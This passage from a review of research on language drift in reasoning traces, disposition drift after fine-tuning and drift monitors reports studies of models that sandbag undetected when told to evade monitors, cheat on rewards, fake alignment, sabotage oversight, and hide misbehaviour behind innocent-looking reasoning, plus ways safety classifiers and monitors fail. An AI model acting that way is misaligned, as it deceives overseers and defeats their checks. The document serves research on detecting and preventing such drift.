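*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that mixing languages can help. It identifies RLVR as the main trigger for switching between English and Chinese, which happened more on harder questions. On the maths benchmark MATH500, models that could switch freely were significantly more accurate than the same models restricted to one language. The paper calls switching a "deliberate strategy", but the restriction also stops a model from writing the words it would normally produce, which could lower accuracy even if switching had no purpose. More convincingly, the researchers trained a small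 classifier to predict which switches would help, and using its predictions improved accuracy over answers in one language.

Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether mixing counts as language drift at all, since bilingual people also switch languages in conversation.

### Illegible passages

Jose (2025) reported that some reasoning models give worse answers when the illegible passages are removed from their reasoning. Sullivan and Koller cite this result as evidence that a model can use text that people cannot read. One part of Jose's evidence is now much weaker.

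Jose asked DeepSeek-R1 each of 100 difficult science questions three times and used GPT-4o to grade how illegible the traces were. Because the model is open, several companies host it, and Jose used one called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the researcher nostalgebraist repeated the test with another provider, Novita. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28. About a fifth of the original traces scored 7 or more, but none of the new ones scored above 5.

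Novita's version was also more accurate, with 40.5% of its answers fully correct compared with 36.6% of Targon's. The difference was larger on the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible, which Targon got wrong 78% of the time and Novita 48%. The gibberish most likely came from Targon setting up the model badly, not from a private language learned in training.

Jose largely accepted this in the comments and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still thought models could make some use of illegible passages, even if legible ones would have been more useful. He also suspected that his results for Qwen models depended less on the provider, though he was not confident. Sullivan and Koller cite separate evidence of illegible reasoning from Panfilov and colleagues (2026), who extracted traces from commercial models.

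Some evidence also suggests that models can improve without drifting so far. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write each training response jointly with a frozen copy of its original version. A random draw decided which of the two wrote each word. The reward still depended only on the final answer, but the model now did better if the weaker copy could continue from what the model had written.

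On competition maths, a Qwen3-4B model trained this way was about as accurate on its own as one trained with ordinary GRPO, and its traces were slightly easier for the original model to predict. The average penalty per token, $-\ln$ of the probability that the original model gave the token, was 0.118, compared with 0.129 for the GRPO model. There was no gain on AIME. These differences are small and measure closeness to the original model, not to human language, but they suggest that training can reduce drift slightly without reducing accuracy.

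### Readable is not the same as monitorable

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the trace what the model is doing. The model card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports lower monitorability at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

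OpenAI attributes the decrease to its finding that Astra has more control over what it writes in its traces and is less likely to include incriminating information. Language drift could also cause such a decrease, but a trace can leave out incriminating information and still be in clear English. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text.

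Astra's language seems to have changed in at least one setting. Jiao and colleagues cite an ARC Prize Foundation report that the model uses an algebraic shorthand it invented to plan its moves in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. It is not clear that the reward caused this. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra also has a new architecture, the looped Transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times and can do more computation between written words. The safety experts in Fortune's article worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until models no longer wrote their reasoning in a form people could read.

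## Can tuning change behaviour it never targeted, and can reasoning hide the change?

A reward for correct answers leaves a model free to change how it words its reasoning. Fine-tuning examples constrain even less of its behaviour, because they usually cover only one domain. Tuning a model on chest X-rays, for example, may also change how it responds to people planning a fraud. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University, uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Disposition drift is a change in those tendencies after somebody modifies the model.

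### Harmless examples, weaker refusals

Even harmless examples can cause disposition drift. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and responses. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions before and after tuning, and GPT-4 scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of responses rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Tuning on Dolly, a similar collection, had a slightly smaller effect.

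Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Tuning may make a model forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful may work against its training to refuse.

Newer models have the same weakness. After Kaplan tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct medical advice, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. The rate for Qwen3.5-9B, answering without reasoning, fell by 31 points. He had not planned these comparisons, and the test had only 35 questions, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

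### Narrow tuning, broad misbehaviour

Tuning can also make a model suggest harmful things that nobody asked for. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and no explanation. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later model. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

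Tuning on the same code did not cause similar misbehaviour when the user in the examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, so the flawed code alone does not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent, which is harmful only if the user doesn't know about the flaw.

Emergent misalignment also differs from the weakened refusals that Qi and colleagues found. The models tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models tuned to accept such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

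Tuning on harmful advice, like tuning on insecure code, can cause misalignment beyond the subject of the training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, respectively, of prompts outside those domains.

Developers can cause the problem without using any bad examples. According to Kaplan, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding tasks. The model became misaligned on six evaluations of behaviour such as sabotage and pretending to be aligned. Safety training on chat prompts then made it look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent.

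Learning to cheat does not always make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Models that barely changed

Some models show little emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues saw almost none in weaker models. Kaplan cites tests by Dickson (2025) on nine open models, in which fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to only 0.68%.

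Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made a broader comparison. They tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets chosen to cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on questions outside the training domain. If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before tuning and $r'$ afterwards, they define the shift as

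$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

An increase from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5, because the rate has moved halfway from 20% to 100%. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. When Domingues and colleagues tuned the models on good answers to the same prompts, the shift was almost zero.

Qwen3.8's apparent resistance may be partly due to the training method. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In Qwen3.8, the added weights reached the attention components of only 16 of the 64 layers, so the tuning may have affected it less than it affected other models.

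Gemma-4's average is low, but its shift in deception is 0.425. Before tuning, the models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the relevant questions. For a model that started at 60%, a shift of 0.425 would mean a rise to 77%. Ministral's high score is also uncertain. The model lost almost 7 points on capability tests, so some of its new errors could come from lost ability rather than a changed disposition.

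Betley and colleagues found the effect strongest in their most capable models, but in this comparison the two newest models changed least, and size made no clear difference. The results so far do not show whether models become more or less vulnerable as they improve. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

An overall score can also miss important changes. Among pairs of tuned models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Tuning on insecure code produced an average score of zero on those questions across the eight models, but it shifted discrimination by 0.18.

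### Lost safety training or a stronger bad character?

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that tuning a model on insecure code erodes its safety training and lets older behaviour return. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after further tuning on insecure code. He measured how likely each was to write a sample answer about wishing to kill dangerous humans. The base model and the insecure-code model gave that answer similar, fairly high probabilities, while the instruction-tuned model gave it a much lower one.

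Giordani also compared the weight changes that different training examples would produce. Insecure code and the same code written for teaching often pushed the weights in unrelated or opposite directions. However, he subtracted a mean before comparing them. If this was the mean over both datasets, the subtraction could have created the opposition. For example, changes of 10 and 12 point the same way, but subtracting their mean of 11 turns them into −1 and 1. He does not claim that this analysis proves his explanation.

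According to Wang and colleagues, tuning on bad examples strengthens a general character the model can adopt. They found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's internal activity. Strengthening this feature made the model misaligned even before tuning, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the tuned versions.

They also tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. Betley and colleagues tuned a base model and found that insecure code led to misaligned answers at a high rate, but secure code did not. Erosion of safety training cannot explain this result, because the base model had none. The exact rate is uncertain because the base model answered everything with code. Betley and colleagues therefore placed their questions inside a web program, where an answer could be both insecure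 code and misaligned.

Tuning can erode a model's safe behaviour and strengthen a bad character at the same time. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open models before and after tuning. Features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm became stronger, while features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. They then looked for the sources of the harmful features in the kind of web text used to train base models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

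The supposedly new character therefore probably existed before tuning, as Giordani also assumes. The remaining disagreement is about whether tuning mainly weakens what restrained that character or strengthens the character itself. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 benign examples to suppress the misalignment caused by tuning on insecure code, which suggests that this tuning had overridden the model's earlier training without erasing it.

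### Raising the share of harmful advice

Kaplan tested how much harmful data it takes to change a model's disposition. He tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase, on 6,000 medical questions. In each run, he replaced a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful answers to the same questions, keeping the number of examples and the amount of training fixed. He compared each model with one tuned only on correct advice to separate the effect of harmful advice from that of tuning in general.

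His main test measured self-interest by checking whether the model would decline resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task required. It had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. Another language model sorted the replies, and only a clear refusal of the extra resources counted as aligned, so hedged replies counted against the model. A second test covered acceptance of human oversight, and a third used the 35 harmful requests.

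In a preliminary run, the average over seven tendencies barely moved even though self-interest worsened by about 18 points, which is why separate tests matter. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study so that a lucky result in the preliminary run would not carry over.

He also ran a null test in which every version of the models answered all the questions twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to come from chance. The self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce.

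The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of each model's self-interest answers that were aligned, compared with the same model tuned only on correct advice. The last column shows how far Qwen's internal activity moved in a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of how far it moved when all the advice was harmful.

| Harmful share | Qwen with reasoning | Qwen without reasoning | Llama | Qwen's internal reading |
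|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning off, Qwen's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, but the same weights seemed unaffected with reasoning on until the share reached 90%. The gap was similar on new medical questions. At a harmful share of 75%, Qwen gave harmful advice on 42% of them without reasoning and 2% with it.

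The internal readings, which Kaplan took with reasoning off, support the view that tuning had changed the model well before the change appeared in the answers it gave after reasoning. At 75%, both the internal reading and the drift without reasoning had reached 71% of their final values. At 50%, they matched less closely, with the reading at 49% and the drift at only 35%.

The reading alone cannot show harm, because correct medical advice moved it about twice as far as the harmful advice then did, without making the model's answers more self-interested.

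Tuning on financial advice had a similar effect on Llama, whose self-interest score was 41 points worse after risky advice than after prudent advice. For Qwen with reasoning on, the difference was only 6 points, and it was no longer statistically significant after Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

### Reasoning as a brake

In another experiment, Kaplan stopped Qwen's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer. At a harmful share of 75%, self-interest drift was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points with up to 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences). At 100%, it was 39.8 points without reasoning and 20.4 points with it. In most of the 256-token runs, Qwen had not finished reasoning when it was cut off. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced drift only a little further, to 4.4 points at 75% and 16.9 points at 100%.

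The size of the drift without reasoning is uncertain. Kaplan measured it three times at 75% and got 30.4, 22.9 and 20.9 points. This is a wide spread for the same weights, but even the smallest value is far above 4.7.

Reasoning also improved the model tuned only on correct advice. Kaplan's figures imply these rates of answers that were not aligned:

| Harmful share | No reasoning | Up to 256 tokens | Reduction |
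|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.6% | 6.1% | 61% |
| 75% | 36.5% | 10.8% | 70% |
| 100% | 55.4% | 26.5% | 52% |

Reasoning therefore reduces bad answers whether or not harmful tuning caused them. If it had removed 61% of them from every model, the drift at 75% would have fallen from 20.9 points to 8.2, most of the way to the measured 4.7. Kaplan argues that such a general improvement can explain only part of the effect. These figures are consistent with that, but they suggest that it explains a large part.

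The harmful tendency is easier to see in relative terms. Without reasoning, the model tuned on 75% harmful advice gave bad answers 2.3 times as often as the one tuned on correct advice. With 256 tokens of reasoning, it still gave them 1.8 times as often. But when nearly all answers are good, a safety test needs many questions to detect that difference.

The tuned model holds back its misbehaviour only while it is allowed to reason. Companies often shorten or turn off reasoning to save time and money, so a tuned model could pass a safety test with full reasoning and then misbehave with less or none.

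Kaplan offers two explanations for the rest of the effect. His training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed Qwen's direct answers more than the answers it gives after reasoning. Alternatively, reasoning may allow the model's original safety training to influence the answer.

To separate these explanations, he replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler. He first used a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but most of the answers were then about the trip, so he switched to repeated dots or a repeated sentence about thinking carefully. At a harmful share of 75%, the drift was 22.9 points with no reasoning, about 15 with either filler, and 4.7 with the model's own reasoning.

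This suggests that much of the effect comes from the content of the reasoning. The filler may have helped by putting Qwen into the mode it uses after reasoning, which would fit the first explanation, but the evidence that filler helped at all is weak. Kaplan compared each filler with no reasoning at harmful shares of 75% and 100%, and only one of the four differences was statistically significant.

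### A brake is different from a hidden motive

MacDiarmid and colleagues found a model planning something harmful in its reasoning trace and then writing a harmless answer. According to Kaplan, between 40% and 80% of the model's misaligned responses combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned final answer.

Kaplan checked for the same pattern by scoring the end of each trace in the self-interest test. At a harmful share of 75%, only 6 of 349 replies had misaligned reasoning and an aligned answer. At 100%, 5 of 335 did, while 22 had aligned reasoning and a misaligned answer.

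Someone monitoring a model by reading its traces might catch a harmful plan there, but at 75% Kaplan's model rarely wrote one. About 95% of its traces were aligned, compared with 97% for the model tuned on correct advice. The harmful tendency was in the weights, but it showed mainly when the model answered without reasoning. This check is fairly rough, because Kaplan had validated the scoring model on answers and not on reasoning.

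Reasoning traces can also look harmless when the answer is harmful. Kaplan reports that Chua and colleagues (2025) tuned a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on harmful medical advice and still found misaligned answers with reasoning on. The reasoning before these answers often read as an innocent justification, and a monitor missed it. This fits Kaplan's result at 100%. But Chua and colleagues did not test mixtures of good and bad advice, or the same model with reasoning off, so it is unclear how well reasoning masks drift in larger models.

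### How far the result might generalise

The study is a single author's preprint on two small models, and most proportions of harmful data had only one training run. A second run at 75% gave a similar result with reasoning on, which makes the main contrast more credible. The point where drift appears, between 75% and 90%, could easily differ for another model or dataset.

Kaplan also caused the drift deliberately. A hospital's training data may contain mistakes, but it's unlikely that three-quarters of its medical advice would be harmful. When 25% of the advice was harmful, the drift without reasoning was 4.7 points, too small for the test to distinguish reliably from zero. The study doesn't show how much drift ordinary tuning or a provider's updates cause.

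A model might behave better when it recognises a test, and two language models rated the questions about 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. But the self-interest questions that looked most like tests produced no more or less drift than the others, so there is no sign that recognising a test distorted the result.

The tuned models sometimes used up their token limit before answering. This happened at least once on 30% of the questions for the model tuned on correct advice and on 40% for the one tuned on entirely harmful advice. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again. The later experiment suggested that the longest reasoning showed more drift, so discarding these attempts may have made the near-zero result at 75% slightly too favourable.

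Harmful examples in the prompt had no visible effect on Qwen's disposition. When Kaplan gave the original model 100 harmful medical answers, presented as its own, its self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score with correct examples. But he tested this only with reasoning on, and in that setting even a model tuned on 75% harmful advice looked normal. The examples might still affect answers given without reasoning.

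### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

In the X-ray and video examples, reasoning had the opposite effect, turning a chance word or an invented detail into a wrong answer. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studies misalignment that reasoning induces. The difference may depend on which part of the model's behaviour is more reliable. The video model's immediate answers were often better than its reasoned ones. Kaplan's tuning had damaged the immediate answers, and reasoning seems to have restored better behaviour from earlier training.

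If so, reasoning could fail to curb harmful answers when tuning has damaged the reasoning too. If a model is trained on harmful answers together with reasoning that justifies them, more thinking might no longer help, or might make the answers worse. Kaplan proposes tuning on answers with reasoning included to see whether reasoning then stops hiding the change.

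## How can drift be detected?

Whether a monitor finds drift depends on what it measures. Kaplan's tuned model, for example, gave normal answers even though its internal activity had clearly changed. A team can check a model's inputs, answers, reasoning traces or internal activity.

### Comparing old and new inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples could plausibly come from the same distribution. For text and images, engineers usually first convert each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar examples close together.

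One common test, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the similarity within each set to the similarity between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are different old examples, $b$ and $b'$ are different new ones, and each bar is an average over pairs. The similarity $k$ is often $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings and $\sigma$ sets the scale. Suppose each embedding is a single number and $\sigma = 1$. If the old examples are at 0 and 1 and the new ones at 2 and 3, the similarity within each set is 0.61 and the average similarity between the sets is 0.22, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.77. To check whether a value is unusually large, engineers shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculate $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ each time. A real value above 95% of the shuffled ones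 raises an alarm.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old examples from new ones. If it beats chance on examples it has not seen, the inputs have changed. High accuracy on the training examples is not evidence of change. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) randomly split a set of unchanged prompts in two and trained a classifier to tell the halves apart. It sorted 94% of its training prompts correctly but did no better than chance on the rest.

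An alarm that uses only unlabelled inputs and the model's answers cannot detect concept drift in the strict sense, a change in $P(y \mid x)$, if the input distribution $P(x)$ stays the same. The answers depend only on the inputs, the fixed weights and chance, so everything the alarm measures has the same distribution as before. The alarm's chance of going off is therefore just its false-alarm rate.

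In the hypertension example, the patients' readings stay the same when the threshold moves from 140 to 130. A test on those readings with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore raise an alarm only 5% of the time, however many patients it covered. A few new labels would work far better. The model is now wrong on 20% of patients, so the chance of finding no errors among 20 randomly chosen patients is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. But whoever labels these patients must use the current guideline.

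### How quickly an input monitor reacts

Leong tested a monitor on four safety classifiers, which score how likely a prompt is to be harmful. The classifiers' weights were fixed, so the scores could change only if the prompts did. The monitor used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. The KS statistic is the largest difference between the shares of old and new scores that fall below the same value. For example, if 90% of the old scores and 60% of the new ones are below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.3.

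Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training). The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counted 86.8% of the runs as successes, excluding those where the alarm came before the shift or also went off on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts overall and ranged from 23.5 to 93.9 for individual combinations of classifier and shift.

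Between 2.0% and 9.5% of the harmless 500-prompt streams caused a false alarm, depending on the classifier. If the same rate held for real traffic, a service with a million prompts a day would have between 40 and 190 false alarms daily.

Real traffic could be even harder to classify. When Leong added code, creative writing and ordinary conversations to the harmless prompts, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Choosing a new threshold using this mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

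The short delays also depend on an abrupt switch to mostly harmful prompts. In a simulation where only 12% of prompts were shifted, the monitor detected the change in 55% of streams, after about 1,400 prompts. It also failed in 38 of 40 runs on attacks designed to make the classifier score harmful prompts as safe, because the scores looked like those of harmless prompts. Leong's experiments therefore measure how well the monitor detects a change in scores, which may or may not come with a loss of accuracy.

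### Adjusting the classifier after an alarm

After an alarm, the team still needs to know which classifications to trust. Leong tried conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. For examples with known labels, the method calculates 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label, then finds a limit that about 90% of these values do not exceed. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the classifier assigns a new prompt a 0.8 probability of being harmless. "Harmless" has a value of 0.2 and goes into the set, while "harmful" has a value of 0.8 and does not. If the set contains both labels or neither, the system abstains.

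Coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label. It should be about 90% if the new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones. On paraphrased harmful prompts, coverage for DeBERTa, one of the smaller classifiers, fell from 91% to 39.5%.

Leong then used a second classifier to distinguish old examples from new prompts, and gave more weight to the old examples that most resembled the new prompts. DeBERTa's coverage recovered to 78.5%. For the other three safety classifiers, the second classifier separated old from new perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight and the adjustment had almost no effect. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers fixed this problem for two of the three on jailbreaks, raising their coverage to 88.5% and 89.5%.

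High coverage does not necessarily make a system useful, because a system that always includes both labels has perfect coverage but always abstains. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained. The adjustment also assumes that the correct label for each prompt has not changed. After a guideline changes, the adjustment would only reweight outdated labels.

### Traffic that engineers cannot read

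Microsoft's engineers, who may not read their users' requests, cannot run such tests on the raw text. ProxyDrift, the system that Levit and colleagues built, instead compares labels on 21 dimensions. A language model assigns 17 of them, and ordinary software adds four more, such as length and language. For each dimension, the system calculates the distance $d$ between the mix of labels in real traffic and in the test set. It then compares $d$ with the average distance $d_{\text{random}}$ after randomly reassigning the test set's shares to different labels:

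$$a = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{d_{\text{random}}}\right)$$

A distance of 0.2 and a random average of 0.5 give a score of 0.6. The overall score is an average that gives less weight to dimensions that largely repeat others.

An older, hand-made set of Excel requests scored 0.284, while a synthetic set scored 0.917. The high score was expected because ProxyDrift generated the synthetic set from the same traffic statistics it used for scoring. The quality ratings are more informative, as the product's average accuracy rating was 4.29 out of 5 on the old set but 3.71 on the synthetic one. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had inflated the ratings, but machine-written requests could also be harder for reasons unrelated to real use.

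The experiments test how well a set of questions matches the traffic, so they do not measure detection delay or false-alarm rate. The labels can also hide important changes. All medical requests share one subject label, so users could switch from asking about blood pressure to asking about a new drug with little effect on the score.

### Harm in a small part of the traffic

An average over all inputs can miss a small but dangerous change. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran several monitors on a classifier of toxic online comments. The distance between the earlier and later comments was 0.08, far below the alarm threshold of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking people for their identity had risen by 3.25 percentage points, and the share that were toxic but missed by the classifier by 1.23 points.

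Only the monitors that used human labels raised an alarm in this comparison. On a second collection, containing deliberately difficult hate speech, the monitors for the classifier's uncertainty and average toxicity score, which need no labels, also raised alarms. The text distance was 0.28, so a slightly lower threshold would have raised an alarm for it too.

The experiments compare fixed batches of comments, so they cannot measure the delay in detecting drift. They also don't compare unchanged batches with each other, which would show how often false alarms occur. The alarm for missed toxic comments went off at a rise of just 0.5 points. With 6,500 comments in each batch, chance alone would produce a rise that large about 13% of the time.

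DriftGuard responds to an alarm by retraining the classifier on 800 recent comments, chosen mainly because the classifier is likely to get them wrong. On the second collection, this raised the share of toxic comments caught from 71.1% to 85.2%. Retraining on a random selection balanced between toxic and harmless comments raised it to a reported 81.7%, but the results for that selection are inconsistent. About 55% of the test comments were toxic, so catching 81.7% of them would leave 10% of all comments toxic and missed, whereas Xin and colleagues report 7.9%. If 7.9% is correct, the classifier caught about 86% of toxic comments after retraining on the random selection, at least as many as with DriftGuard's selection.

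### Asking the same questions again

To detect a change in the model itself, a team can keep a fixed set of questions, often called probes, and put them to every version. The comparisons of GPT-4 versions worked this way. The main difficulty is that small changes require many questions. To detect a difference between failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting it) at the 5% significance level, the number of independent cases per version is roughly

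$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 13% takes $7.85 \times 0.2031 / 0.0009$, or about 1,770 cases per version. If the rate rises to 20% instead, about 200 cases per version are enough, but a rise to 11% takes nearly 15,000.

Paraphrases of one question are not independent cases, so Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* counts each question, with its six paraphrases, as one unit. If the answers to the paraphrases have a correlation of 0.5, six of them are equivalent to $6/(1 + 5 \times 0.5)$, or about 1.7, independent cases, and a set of 180 such prompts is equivalent to only about 51.

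Asking both versions the same questions can greatly reduce the number needed to detect a change, because only the questions on which they differ provide evidence of one. Suppose that on 4% of all questions the new version fails and the old one passes, and on 1% the reverse happens. The failure rate rises by 3 points, and about 435 questions are enough to detect the rise. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, using the same questions would not reduce the number needed.

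Many answers need a judge to grade them, usually another language model, and its mistakes make changes harder to detect. Suppose the judge correctly fails 90% of bad answers and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. True failure rates of 10% and 13% are then measured as 13.5% and 16.05%. The difference shrinks from 3 points to 2.55, and the number of cases needed to detect it without pairing rises from 1,770 to about 3,040.

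A constant bias in the judge does little harm to a comparison, but a change in the judge can look like drift. For example, consider a model that fails on 10% of questions and a judge that catches 90% of those failures. If an update makes the judge wrongly fail 8% of good answers instead of 5%, the measured failure rate rises from 13.5% to 16.2%, even though the model hasn't changed. A team should keep the judge's version fixed or have the new judge grade the old answers again. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the tested model, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

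Judges can also fail without an error message. Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens, and all three used up the limit before writing a valid score for any of 100 prompts. Software that replaces an empty response with a default score would record these failures as real results.

A fixed set of questions cannot detect drift on subjects it leaves out. An outdated answer key is worse, because a model that calls a reading of 135 normal will keep passing if the key still uses the old guideline. Rare failures are also easy to miss. Even if none of 300 independent answers is harmful, the true rate could be about 1%. Kaplan's results showed that a test with reasoning on can miss drift that appears with reasoning off.

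### Editing the reasoning

Two versions of a model can give the same answers while relying on their reasoning to different degrees. To check for this, a team can save reasoning traces from the old version, change one step in each and have both versions finish them. The change might be to a patient's systolic pressure, from 135 to 125, which should change the diagnosis, or to the day of the appointment, which should not. The question should stay the same, because changing it as well would test something else. The team also needs completions of the unedited traces to show how often the answer changes by chance.

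If the new version changes its diagnosis less often after the team edits the blood pressure in the trace, it may depend less on its written reasoning, or it may have become better at noticing that the trace contradicts the patient's record. The team has to read some of the completions to tell which. Both versions should continue the same saved traces. This isolates the effect of the model continuing the trace, which Von Recum and colleagues found was the main influence on recovery from errors.

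Resampling from a fork, as Bigelow and colleagues did, gives more detail. By the formula above, distinguishing an 80% rate of pneumonia diagnoses after "opacity" from a 60% rate after "shadow" takes about 80 completions per word. Testing two words at each of ten forks in each of 100 traces would therefore take about 160,000 completions, so the method is better suited to investigating a few failures than to constant monitoring.

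Cutting a reasoning trace short and making the model answer at once takes less compute than letting it continue, because each test needs only a brief answer. Yu and colleagues measured causal importance this way. But the model then can't correct an error later in the trace.

These experiments studied how models reason. They did not test an alarm that compares successive versions of a model, so they provide no false-alarm rate or detection delay for such an alarm. A sensitive answer also does not guarantee sound reasoning, as the two-hospital example showed.

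A second model can instead read the traces and look for signs of misbehaviour. This takes fewer resources, but training a model to avoid being flagged can make the second model useless as a monitor. Kaplan reports that Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever the monitor caught it, and the model learned to keep misbehaving while writing innocent-looking reasoning.

### Reading the model's internal activity

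As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. To find one, researchers average the activations under prompts that encourage the trait, then subtract the average under prompts that discourage it. For example, if the averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). If tuning then shifts the model's average activation by (1, 2), the model has moved $1 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.2$ units towards the trait.

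Persona vectors can also steer a model during training. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes a procedure that adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Because the vector already pushes the model towards the trait, the training examples should change the weights less in that direction. Once the vector is removed after training, the model should show less of the trait than it would have without steering.

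In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), increasing the steering strength from 1 to 5 also raised accuracy on FoQA, a Faroese question-answering test, from 42.5% to 48.9%. The researchers were unsure why but suggested that the steering vector may have kept the model from fitting its training examples too closely.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable, so a vector that works may not be the only one that would. The paper also reports that the standard method of contrasting prompts failed to recover some safety-related behaviours in certain models.

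Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along the direction for each trait. They used a statistical model to predict the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, having fitted it to earlier tuning runs in which they had measured that share directly. They called a checkpoint dangerous if the share exceeded 6%.

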